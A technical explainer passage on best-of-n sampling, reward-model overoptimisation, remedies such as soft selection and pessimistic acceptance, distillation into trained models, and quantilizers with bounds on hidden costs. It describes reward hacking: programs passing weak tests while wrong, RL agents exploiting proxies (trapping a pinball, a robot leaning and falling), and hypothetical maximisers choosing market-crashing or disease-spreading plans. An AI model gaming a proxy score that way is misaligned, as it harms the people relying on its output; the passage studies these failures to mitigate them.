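A pass-or-fail score can't keep rising with more samples, but an imperfect test still limits how often the chosen program is correct. Suppose that 10% of a model's programs for some task are correct, 5% are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. Sampling until a program passes will return a correct one two-thirds of the time. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some program passes, but it can't raise the success rate above two-thirds.

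In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling with HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to HumanEval's programming problems. They used the original tests to select programs and the larger set to grade them, with at least 200 samples per problem. For example, in one problem, a function should return only the positive numbers from a list. One program also converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

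Weaker models wrote more of these false positives. Some wrote so many that, even among programs that passed the original tests, theirs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt. Using those tests, such a model could not catch up no matter how many samples it drew. The same pattern appeared on a second set of programming problems. The false positives were also worse in other ways, such as following the requested naming style less often.

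Whether to keep sampling also depends on how bad it is to return a wrong program. Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program, 0 for returning nothing, and a penalty for a false positive. With a penalty of 4, returning a program has a higher expected score than returning nothing only if the program has more than an 80% chance of being correct. The best limit on attempts was then at most five for all four models in this comparison, even if computation was free. This is because easy problems usually get a passing program within a few attempts, and the remaining problems are harder, so their passing programs are more likely to be false positives.

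The best limit varied a lot between models, though, and for some it was much higher at low penalties. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They used tests written by people. Such tests are rarely available for a new task, and tests written by a language model could be better or worse. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it accepts only valid proofs.

### Finding where to stop

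The simplest remedy for overoptimisation is to choose n well. Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure for this called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of completions with both proxy scores and true scores, converts the proxy scores to quantiles, and calculates the n at which expected true quality stops rising.

For example, suppose that a completion at quantile u has an average true quality of u − u^100. Quality then rises with the score for most of the range, reaching 0.94 at quantile 0.95, but falls to 0.62 at quantile 0.99 and to 0 at the very top. The expected quality of best-of-n is:

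n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100)

This is 0.49 for a single draw, peaks at 0.82 for n = 10, and falls back to 0.49 at n = 100 and to 0.09 at n = 1,000. So best-of-100 may be no better than a single draw even when the score is correct for 95% of completions.

HedgeTune works only if someone supplies the true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use. The best n can also differ between prompts, so calibrating on a mixed set of prompts gives only a compromise.

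Best-of-n's expected quality can change direction more than once as n grows, even when the measure of true quality is bounded. Their theory states that it either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point, which is too general. Suppose that true quality is normally distributed (capped far from the average, to keep it bounded) and that one completion in 1,000 has a flaw that adds 10 points to its score. The winner's average quality is about 2.3 at n = 100. It falls to 0.9 at n = 3,000, when the pool usually contains a few flawed completions. By n = 100,000, the pool contains about a hundred of them, the best of those wins, and average quality is back up to 2.5. A procedure that looks for a single turning point could stop at the bottom of the dip, so plotting the whole curve is worthwhile.

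### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws n completions as usual but picks the winner at random, giving completion i a probability proportional to:

e^(λ × score of i)

At λ = 0 every completion is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the four solutions about Maya's tickets, with scores of 0.12, 0.55, 0.91 and 0.20, the method with λ = 5 picks the correct solution 82% of the time and the runner-up 14% of the time. With a good score, this is worse than always picking the best, but sometimes returning another completion is useful if the top-scoring one is often wrong.

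Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with an artificial true score that disagreed with the proxy only for the top 5% of answers. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ had an expected true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, much as Gao and colleagues had, and in some runs added errors to 25% of the training labels. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ kept its peak true score in cases where ordinary best-of-n declined at large n. When the proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score.

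The method has two settings, n and λ. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, it also uses the size of the scores, so an extreme score can still dominate. With λ = 1, a completion that scores 100 is almost certain to be chosen over one that scores 5. Converting the scores to quantiles first, as Khalaf and colleagues do in HedgeTune, avoids this.

The same paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which randomises the number of draws. It picks a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many draws. With μ = 3, it makes four draws on average, but 5% of the time it makes only one. When scores are uniformly distributed, as quantiles are, it closely matches the ideal reinforcement learning solution, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher for the same expected score. However, ordinary best-of-n is already close to the best possible win rate for its KL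 divergence, so Best-of-Poisson can improve on it only slightly. It is also no safer against a bad score. In the experiments, its true score rose and fell much like that of best-of-n, and μ needs the same calibration as n.

Regularised best-of-n, proposed in 2024, keeps the rule of picking the highest number but changes the number. One version adds a term for how probable the completion is under the base distribution:

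score + β × log probability

Suppose that completion A scores 2.0 with a log probability of −140, and B scores 1.8 with a log probability of −120. Ordinary best-of-n picks A. Adding β times the log probability to each score, with β = 0.02, gives totals of −0.8 for A and −0.6 for B, so B wins. The rationale is that the reward model has probably seen fewer texts like A and is more likely to be wrong about it. This method requires access to the log probabilities and one more setting, and it favours short texts because it uses total log probability. With a very large β, it picks the most probable candidate, and Zenn and Geiping's results suggest that probability is an unreliable guide to correctness. Khalaf and colleagues say that earlier remedies, including regularisation, have had varied success.

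QAlign, a method from 2025, repeatedly revises one text instead of choosing from a pool. At each step it cuts the current text at a random point and has the model write a new ending. Apart from a correction for length, it always keeps the new text if the score rises, and keeps it with probability e^(−drop/β) if the score falls. With β = 0.5, it accepts a one-point drop 14% of the time. Over many steps, the distribution of texts approaches the ideal reinforcement learning distribution for that β. Extra computation therefore brings the output closer to a fixed target, whereas in best-of-n it selects more strongly for high scores. However, QAlign must run its steps one after another, while best-of-n can generate all its candidates at once.

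### Limiting the influence of high scores

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) approach the problem through worst-case guarantees. They measure a reward model's error by ε, the square root of its mean squared error over the base distribution. If a score is exact for all but one output in 10,000, which it overrates by a full point, ε is only 0.01. But if the overrated outputs get the highest scores, best-of-10,000 returns one of them 63% of the time.

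They compare best-of-n with a better policy and bound how much true quality it loses. If scores run from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is:

C/n + ε√n

C measures how hard it is to find the better policy's answers in the base distribution. For a policy that picks at random from the best 1% of outputs, C is 100. Huang and colleagues call C "coverage", but it is different from pass@k. The first term shrinks as more draws find better answers, and the second grows as they find more of the reward model's mistakes. With C = 100 and ε = 0.001, the sum reaches its minimum of 0.09 at about n = 3,400. The best possible guarantee for any method is proportional to ε√C, which is 0.01 here. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n can't achieve this best guarantee at any n.

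The trouble is that n does two jobs, searching for good answers and limiting how far to trust the score. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates them by adding a setting β for caution:

1. Draw N completions and score them.
2. Find the cutoff at which the average of max(0, (score − cutoff)/β) over these completions is exactly 1. This quantity is a completion's weight.
3. Draw new completions one at a time, and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any score could have.
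4. Return the first accepted completion. If none of N passes, return one further draw.

For the four scores from Maya's problem and β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.53. The solutions scoring 0.91 and 0.55 have weights of 3.8 and 0.2, and the other two have weights of zero. If the highest possible score is 1, the largest possible weight is 4.7, so the program accepts a new solution scoring 0.91 with probability 81% and one scoring 0.55 with probability 4%. The weights grow only linearly with the score, and β limits how large they can get, even as N increases.

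With the right β, InferenceTimePessimism achieves the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor, and the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. Its actual performance can still decline somewhat if it starts out better than guaranteed. In an experiment on GSM8K with an open reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy rose and stayed up.

The guarantee requires more samples. In the example with C = 100 and ε = 0.001, the algorithm needs on the order of 10,000 draws, compared with about 3,400 for best-of-n at its best setting, and it draws a second batch after computing the cutoff. The ideal β also depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown, though Huang and colleagues found β easier to tune than n.

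They also note that the ideal reinforcement learning distribution, which QAlign aims for, can fall short of the best guarantee at every β. But best-of-n with a well-chosen n does nearly as well as any method when the better policy never makes an output much more likely than the base distribution does.

### When smoothing helps

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, published at ICLR 2026, analyzes when soft best-of-n should beat ordinary best-of-n. It bounds the regret, which is the gap in expected true quality between a method and the best possible policy. With many draws, the bound for soft best-of-n has two main parts.

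Part of the loss comes from the reward model's errors. When λ is near 0, the relevant error is the mean squared error. Large errors get more weight as λ rises, and for ordinary best-of-n the relevant error is the largest squared error on any output. For a score that overrates one output in 10,000 by a point, the square root of this measure is 0.01 near λ = 0, 0.05 at λ = 5 and 1 for ordinary best-of-n. The rest of the loss comes from sometimes passing over the top completion. It is proportional to 1/λ, and it is larger when the truly best outputs are rare in the base distribution.

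Smoothing therefore improves the bound if some value of λ reduces the error part by more than it increases the loss from missed opportunities. This is most likely when the reward model makes a few large mistakes and good outputs are common. If the score is perfect, ordinary best-of-n has the better bound. These comparisons are between upper bounds, so they suggest when smoothing should help but don't prove that it will in a particular case.

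An experiment in the 2025 workshop version of *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* fits this account. A 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to expose unsafe behaviour, and either a strong or a weak reward model chose among its answers. With the weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n chose worse answers at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced this decline. Another language model judged the quality of the answers, and its judgements are also only a proxy for true quality.

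## The cost of n samples, and training a model to do without them

Best-of-n generates and scores n completions for every one it returns. With n = 64 and answers of 500 tokens, returning one answer requires generating 32,000 tokens and running the judge 64 times. Scoring is usually faster than generating, because a judge can process a whole completion in one pass, while the generator has to produce it token by token.

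A program can generate the 64 completions in parallel because they don't depend on each other, so the user waits roughly as long as it takes to generate the longest one and score them all. Memory limits how many can be generated at once, because a GPU stores intermediate results for every token of every text in progress. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) could complete at most 120 responses at once on one H100 GPU. Best-of-480 therefore took either four GPUs or four times as long, and best-of-3,840 needed the equivalent of 32 GPUs. At 120 responses per GPU, n = 60,000, the largest value in Gao and colleagues' experiments, would take 500 GPUs.

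### Dropping weak candidates early

Much of a GPU's memory is empty when generation starts, because every text is still short. Sun and colleagues use this spare room in a method called speculative rejection:

1. Start far more completions than the GPU could finish, for example 5,000.
2. When memory is almost full, score the unfinished texts with the reward model.
3. Stop the lowest-scoring fraction α and continue the rest.
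4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the remaining texts are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

With α = 0.5, five rounds reduce 5,000 texts to about 156. With α = 0 and a starting number that fits in memory, the method is ordinary best-of-n.

Speculative rejection works only if the score of an unfinished text predicts its final score. For one prompt asking how to hack into someone's bank account, a response that began by refusing scored 2.92 when unfinished and 8.19 when complete, while one that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and then −0.50. Out of 1,000 responses, stopping every one that scored below 2.92 after 256 tokens would have kept the response with the highest final score and saved about 85.5% of the tokens. Nobody can know the ideal cutoff in advance, so this is the most that a single cutoff at that point could have saved on this prompt.

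With the base model Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, speculative rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs, or 1,920 to 3,840 samples, to match. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned version of Llama, whose shorter answers leave fewer rounds of rejection. Some of the advantage may come from software, since Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient program for their own method but ran best-of-n with a standard library function.

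They also asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare the selected answers with those from best-of-120, using a different reward model for the selection:

| Win rate against best-of-120 | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-960 | 67.5% | 59.2% | 50.4% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative rejection, α = 0.5 | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

For Mistral-7B, speculative rejection falls between the two versions of best-of-n, as one would expect of an approximation that uses less compute. For Llama-3-8B, it beats best-of-3,840 by 14 points, which is harder to explain. Perhaps rejecting weak openings also removes some answers that the reward model would have overrated once they were complete.

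The method can also discard a completion that starts badly but ends well, and most reward models are trained only on complete answers. Sun and colleagues suggest using a model that predicts the final score from any point in the text. Cobbe and colleagues' token-by-token verifier already did this for school mathematics.

### Choosing n for each prompt

Another way to save samples is to draw fewer for prompts that don't need them. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) gives an example with two prompts and a budget of 50 samples. A sample succeeds 95% of the time on one prompt and 5% on the other. With 25 samples each, the expected number of prompts with at least one success is 1.72 out of 2. If the program instead draws 10 for each and then gives the remaining 30 to a prompt that has had no success, the expected number is 1.87.

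Their method, adaptive best-of-n, does the same with continuous scores. It draws some completions for every prompt in a batch and fits a smooth curve to each prompt's scores. From the curve, it estimates how much each further draw would raise the best score, and it assigns the remaining draws one by one to the prompt with the largest expected gain. This allocation is the best possible if the curves are accurate, because each extra draw on a prompt adds no more than the one before. The program then generates all the remaining completions in parallel, so the method takes only two rounds of generation.

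Raman and colleagues tested 12 combinations of language model and reward model on batches of five prompts, with an average of 120 samples per prompt. The first round used 90 of the 120, so the method could reallocate only a quarter of the samples. Its total reward for a batch was higher than that of an equal allocation 54% to 62% of the time, depending on the combination. These figures are medians over 50 batches, and 50% would mean no improvement. The method was also competitive with equal allocations that used 20% more samples. Larger batches generally improved the results because they gave the method more choice about where to allocate samples.

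These savings are much smaller than those from speculative rejection, and the method needs several prompts at once. It also gives more samples to prompts whose scores vary widely, whether the variation reflects quality or errors in the reward model. Both methods only reduce the compute needed for selection. If the score is flawed, using less compute to reach the equivalent of n = 3,000 may just make overoptimisation easier.

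### Fine-tuning on the best samples

Instead of paying for extra samples on every query, developers can pay once, by training a model so that a single draw resembles the winner of n draws. The simplest approach is to run best-of-n on many prompts and fine-tune on the winners. The loss for each winner y is:

loss = −log(model's probability of y)

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the distribution that minimises the average loss is exactly the best-of-n distribution. In the example of Maya's tickets, ideal training on the winners of best-of-4 would raise the success rate of a single attempt from 25% to 68%, the rate best-of-4 reaches with a perfect scorer.

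OpenAI trained some of its GPT-3 models in a similar way. Its model index for researchers describes a method called FeedME, which fine-tunes on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that human labellers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The index lists text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 among the resulting models. FeedME differs from best-of-n because it uses a fixed minimum score, as strict rejection sampling does, so a prompt contributes no model sample if none earns a 7. Setting best_of to 5 on these models meant selecting from a distribution that training on selected samples had already changed.

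In practice, fine-tuning on winners alone improves a model slowly. Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvement over the starting model. The method also did poorly in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024), which compared the reward each method gained with how far it moved the model from its starting point. One reason is that fine-tuning on winners ignores the losing samples, which contain information about what to avoid.

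### Matching the best-of-n distribution

Three methods from 2024 use more of that information. They differ partly in how they measure the distance between the model and the best-of-n distribution. KL divergence averages over outputs from one of the two distributions, and its value depends on which one. The forward divergence averages over best-of-n's outputs, so it is large if the model rarely writes something that best-of-n often returns. The backward divergence averages over the model's outputs and is large if the model often writes something that best-of-n rarely returns.

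Fine-tuning on winners minimises the forward divergence, which can leave the model spread over too many outputs, while minimising the backward divergence can make it too narrow. Suppose best-of-n returns two good answers equally often and nothing else. A model that always gives the first answer has a backward divergence of 0.69 nats, but its forward divergence is infinite because it never gives the second. A model that gives each good answer a quarter of the time and a bad one half the time has a forward divergence of 0.69 nats and an infinite backward divergence.

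Variational best-of-n, the method of Amini and colleagues, minimises the backward divergence. If repeated completions are rare, this is equivalent to maximising:

(n − 1) × average of log u − KL divergence from the base distribution

Here u is a completion's quantile under the base distribution. This is the usual reinforcement learning objective with log u as the score and β = 1/(n − 1), so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can optimise it. The logarithm penalises bad outputs more than it rewards excellent ones. Moving from quantile 0.1 to 0.5 raises the score by 1.61, while moving from 0.5 to 0.9 raises it by 0.59.

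Before training, a program estimates u by sampling completions from the base distribution and counting how many score lower. In a test on 5,000 prompts, estimates from 250 and 600 samples were statistically indistinguishable. The choice of n affects only the formula, so training towards best-of-100 takes no more samples than training towards best-of-10.

Amini and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, comparing four training methods at many settings. Of the results that no other trained model beat on both win rate and KL divergence, variational best-of-n produced 50%, direct preference optimisation (a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers) 42%, and ordinary reinforcement learning 4%. Actual best-of-n sampling did better than all four methods, and it also stayed ahead when they trained a larger model to summarise Reddit posts. In one example from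 the paper, the starting model's summary scored 3.08, the variational method's 6.79 and best-of-100's 9.18, so variational training achieved about 61% of best-of-100's gain.

BOND, short for best-of-n distillation, combines the two divergences. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, minimise:

(1 − β) × forward divergence + β × backward divergence

This β is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the KL penalty above. In a summarisation experiment with n = 8, β = 0.5 reduced both divergences, while training on either one alone did less to reduce the other.

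BOND also avoids drawing many samples at once. It trains the model towards the best-of-2 distribution of a reference copy, called the anchor, then updates the anchor and repeats. Each round doubles n, because the best of two best-of-2 samples is the best of four original draws, so six rounds give best-of-64. This assumes that each round of training succeeds, since errors carry over to the next.

The practical version takes one sample from the model in training and two from the anchor for each prompt. To reduce the forward divergence, it fine-tunes the model on the better anchor sample. To reduce the backward divergence, it gives the model's own sample a reward of −log 16, or about −2.77, if that sample scores below both anchor samples, and 0 otherwise. The average of this crude reward is close to log u for poor outputs. A sample at quantile u = 0.5 scores below both anchor samples a quarter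 of the time, so its average reward is −0.69, exactly log 0.5. At quantile 0.1 the average is −2.25, compared with −2.30 for log 0.1.

On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, this version achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning at any of four penalty strengths. Google used it to train the released Gemma 1.1 models. But because the anchor keeps moving, the effective n grows during training, so developers still have to decide when to stop. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that using log quantiles makes the method more robust to errors in the reward model. But best-of-n also ignores the size of scores and still overoptimises, so any such advantage is likely to be limited.

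The method of Gui and colleagues, called BoNBoN, trains on both the best and the worst of n samples. One part of its loss is the fine-tuning loss on the best sample. The other part is:

(log(model's odds of best over worst / base odds of best over worst) − target)²

The target is what best-of-n would achieve on average:

target = (n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8 this is 18.15, so best-of-8 typically multiplies the odds of the best sample over the worst by about 76 million. A model can meet this target while making both samples less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls by a larger factor. When Gui and colleagues trained with this part of the loss alone, the model tended to write very long responses. Adding the fine-tuning loss prevented this.

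With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, BoNBoN reached a win rate of around 85% on a set of dialogues, compared with a theoretical 88.9% for best-of-8. Other training methods with comparable win rates nearly doubled the length of the responses. But in the film review experiment, BoNBoN supplied only 4% of the unbeaten results for win rate. Each team found its own method best. These comparisons relied on reward models or classifiers, not people, so they don't establish which method comes closest to best-of-n.

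Training also can't reproduce everything that selection does. If the score comes from running tests, best-of-n runs them on finished programs and uses the results to choose one. A trained model has to write its program without those results, so it can match best-of-n only to the extent that it learns to predict them.

### Does a trained model still gain from many samples?

If a model matched best-of-n exactly, taking the best of m samples from it would still help, because the result would have the same distribution as the best of m × n samples from the base model. In practice, training can remove rare good outputs, and then the base model may do as well as the trained model when both get many attempts.

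Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared the coverage (pass@k) of base models with that of versions trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly raised the probability of solutions that the base models could already produce.

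For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0%. Training then raises the average success rate on one attempt from 15.5% to 40%, but lowers coverage with 256 attempts from about 96% to 50%.

One reply is that lucky guesses count towards coverage in mathematics, and a base model with hundreds of attempts gets many chances to make them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a solution only if its reasoning is also correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent contest problems, even at large k. This result depends on how well another language model can check the reasoning.

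*ProRL* (2025) instead questions whether earlier training runs were long and varied enough. After much longer training on a wider range of tasks, its model solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt, though coverage at large k still fell on some other tasks. The loss that Yue and colleagues found is therefore common with this kind of training, but not inevitable.

In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (November 2026), Wang and Ying found a similar range of outcomes in image generators. They trained models by reinforcement learning and tested them on harder prompts, with up to 128 images for each. On prompts for human-preferred images, the trained models kept their lead over the original model as n grew. On prompts for written words in the image, the lead shrank. On prompts that combine several objects, such as "two flamingos and five pink rabbits", the original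 model eventually overtook the trained ones.

If training changes the score at quantile u by D(u), the trained model leads the original under best-of-n by the average of D(u) weighted by n × u^(n−1), the density of the winning sample's quantile. As n grows, this average depends increasingly on changes near the top. Suppose training adds 0.1 to every score below quantile 0.95 and subtracts 0.1 from every score above it. The trained model leads by 0.09 with one sample, falls behind at n = 14, and trails by 0.09 at n = 64.

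Wang and Ying also tested a remedy called QUPO. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected score of one sample, while QUPO maximises a weighted sum of the expected best-of-k scores for several values of k. The table gives results on the prompts that combine objects, with FlowGRPO as the ordinary method:

| Images per prompt | Original model | FlowGRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
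| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.533 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

QUPO's lead shrank from 0.048 with one image to 0.015 with 128. On a second set of prompts, its lead at 128 images was under 0.002. The experiment used the same score to select and grade the images, so it measures whether good outputs were available, not whether an imperfect judge would find them. The formula applies equally to text, but the size of the effect may be different for language models.

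### Parallel sampling in current products

Several developers said in 2025 that their most expensive products used parallel computation. OpenAI said GPT-5 pro uses it when answering, and xAI said Grok 4 Heavy considers several hypotheses at once. Google said Gemini 2.5 Deep Think generates many ideas in parallel and may revise or combine them before it answers. If it combines them, the final answer need not be one of the original candidates, so this method is broader than best-of-n.

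Anthropic gave a more exact description when it announced Claude 4 in May 2025, though for a coding benchmark, not its ordinary service. It used best-of-n with two kinds of score, sampling several attempts, discarding those that broke the visible tests, and choosing among the rest with an internal scoring model.

These announcements omit most of the details needed to compare the products with best-of-n. They don't give the number of parallel attempts for an ordinary query, and OpenAI, xAI and Google don't explain in their product descriptions how the system scores the attempts or how often it combines them. The developers have since released newer models, so the published descriptions may not apply to current products.

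## Quantilizers, and how best-of-n compares with them

Most remedies for overoptimisation need some knowledge of the score's errors, such as their average size or the n at which true quality peaks. Quantilizers are meant for cases where nobody knows which outputs the score gets wrong, but typical outputs of the base distribution are fairly safe. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed them in 2015.

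### An incomplete utility function

Theorists often model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximiser. A utility function scores how good each outcome is, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected score. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's paper, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market. If its utility function counts only profit, the system has no reason to avoid a profitable plan that also crashes the market.

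The crash is a hidden cost, meaning harm that the utility function does not include. Stronger optimisation can make hidden costs much more likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart, a form of Goodhart's law in which optimisation pushes choices out of the range where the proxy and the true goal are correlated. Weak optimisation stays inside that range, so the problem may not appear until optimisation gets stronger.

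Taylor instead proposes picking at random from the best actions in a base distribution, for example one that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. Suppose the goal is to lower cancer rates, and the highest-scoring plan works by spreading some other fatal disease. A maximiser would choose that plan, but people would hardly ever propose it, so a random choice from the top 1% of human plans would rarely select it. With a language model, the actions are completions and the score takes the place of expected utility.

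### The definition

For a fraction q between 0 and 1, a q-quantilizer does the following:

1. Rank all possible outputs by score.
2. Starting from the best, keep outputs until their base probabilities add up to q.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to base probability.

Each output in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before. If an output straddles the cutoff, it gets the probability that is left over. With q = 0.25 and five possible outputs, the result is:

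| Output, from worst to best | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0% | 0 |
| C | 15% | 40% | 2.7 |
| D | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| E | 5% | 20% | 4 |

D and E make up only 15% of the base distribution, so the quantilizer takes the other 10% from C.

A quantilizer with q = 1 draws from the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser that always picks the best output the base distribution can produce. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes these extremes as imitation and optimisation.

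MIRI presents quantilization as a precise version of satisficing, or settling for an action that is good enough. One objection to satisficing is that an agent could satisfice by building a maximiser, since the maximiser's actions would presumably be good enough. A q-quantilizer limits this risk because building a maximiser is itself an action, which it takes at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution would. If the base distribution is modelled on human actions and people almost never build maximisers, a quantilizer with a moderate q almost never does either.

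### The bound on hidden cost

A procedure's probability multiplier is the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any output above its base probability. For a q-quantilizer, the multiplier is at most 1/q, which gives a bound on expected hidden cost:

expected cost = sum of (new probability × cost)

≤ sum of (base probability / q × cost)

= (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

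A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

Suppose one in a million human trading plans would cause a crash costing £1 billion, and no other plan has a hidden cost. The expected hidden cost of a random plan is £1,000. For a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most £100,000, equivalent to one crash in 10,000 plans. If the plans that cause crashes are the most profitable ones, a maximiser might choose one every time. The quantilizer's bound still holds in that case, and it doesn't require anyone to know which plans cause crashes.

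The bound is useful only if the base distribution's expected hidden cost is small. If one human plan in 50 caused a crash, a bound that allowed a hundredfold increase would allow a crash every time. The bound also covers only a single choice, and repeated choices can form a sequence that is much less likely under the base distribution.

The proof also requires that costs are never negative. Suppose half of the outputs have a hidden cost of 10 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 10, so the average cost is zero. If the harmful half scores higher, a 0.5-quantilizer samples only from that half. Its expected hidden cost is then 10, which exceeds the bound of twice the average cost, or zero.

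Carey works out what happens when hidden benefits are possible. If no output has a hidden benefit greater than b, and the base distribution has an average hidden cost of at most k, the bound becomes:

k/q + b × (1 − q)/q

This follows from adding b to every hidden cost so that none is negative, applying the original bound, and subtracting b again. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the bound is 10 if there are no hidden benefits and 28 if they can be as large as 2.

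Carey shows that if hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximisation, not from a quantilizer in between. The base distribution's average may look acceptable only because one output has an enormous hidden benefit that offsets the harm from the others. A quantilizer that discards this output can cause as much harm as a maximiser while scoring lower. If neither harms nor benefits are limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

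### Why no other procedure does better

By Taylor's optimality theorem, no procedure that makes each output at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution has a higher expected score than a q-quantilizer. A q-quantilizer gives the best output as much probability as this limit allows, then does the same for the second best, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other procedure within the limit gives some of that probability to lower-ranked outputs, which can't raise the expected score.

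The multiplier is the right thing to limit because it is the largest factor by which a procedure can raise the expected hidden cost. If a procedure makes some output t times as likely, and all the hidden cost comes from that output, the expected cost is t times the base distribution's. If a procedure can return an output that the base distribution never would, the increase has no bound.

This is why a quantilizer chooses at random. Even a seemingly moderate rule, such as always returning the output at the 95th percentile, has a multiplier of a billion if that output has a base probability of one in a billion. Carey points out that the same problem affects methods that always choose the action with the highest weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour.

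Another option is to discard the very top of the distribution, where the score may be least reliable. Picking at random between the 85th and 95th percentiles has the same multiplier as picking from the top 10%, but its mean quantile is 0.90 instead of 0.95, so it lowers the expected score without improving the worst case. It can still be a good idea if there is evidence, which Taylor's theorem does not assume, that the errors are concentrated at the top, as in the heavy-tailed example with one large error among thousands of completions.

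The theorem doesn't say which q to use. If k is the base distribution's average hidden cost, measured in the same units as the score, expected true quality is at least the expected score minus k/q. With quantiles as scores and k = 0.005:

| q | Expected score | Highest possible expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
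| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.495 |

The best q in this example is 0.1, and the 0.01-quantilizer has no better guarantee than a single draw. In practice, k is hard to estimate because people don't know what the score leaves out.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks where the proxy score differed from the true goal. In one, a car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but the proxy score rewards being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot should hop forward without falling, but the proxy score rewards leaning. In the third, a pinball game, the player can score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want.

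The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to copy the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. Carey compared them with networks that copied all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning on the proxy score. Reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball indefinitely.

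The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on every task. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Carey's abstract overstates the result by saying that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks.

The cost bound applies only to the pinball task, because in the other two the true reward could exceed the proxy by any amount. Yet quantilization helped most with hopping, one of those two. The experiments may depart from the theory partly because a network trained on a few demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer. For hopping, the top 1% of the data was about 38 demonstrations.

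### Best-of-n has the same bound

Best-of-n can return an output only if at least one of the n draws produces it. If the output has base probability p, the chance of this is at most n × p, so best-of-n has a multiplier of at most n. For example, best-of-16 returns a one-in-a-million output with probability at most 16 in a million, however bad the scorer is. If hidden costs are never negative, the expected hidden cost of best-of-n is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution, which is the same guarantee as for a 1/n-quantilizer.

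The argument doesn't depend on the score, so it applies to every procedure that returns one of n independent draws. Majority voting, soft best-of-n and regularised best-of-n all have multipliers of at most n. Land's system for visual puzzles does not have this bound, because its judges can write a new grid that isn't among the candidates.

Sessa and colleagues point out that best-of-n raises a high-scoring output's probability by a smaller factor if the output is common, because several draws may produce it. With n = 16, the top-scoring output becomes almost 16 times as likely if its base probability is one in a million, 14.9 times as likely if it is 1%, and twice as likely if it is 50%.

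The bound is strong for small n but weak for the largest values researchers have tested. With n = 60,000, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a flaw that appears in one draw out of 100,000 could appear in 45% of selected answers if the scorer always ranked it highest.

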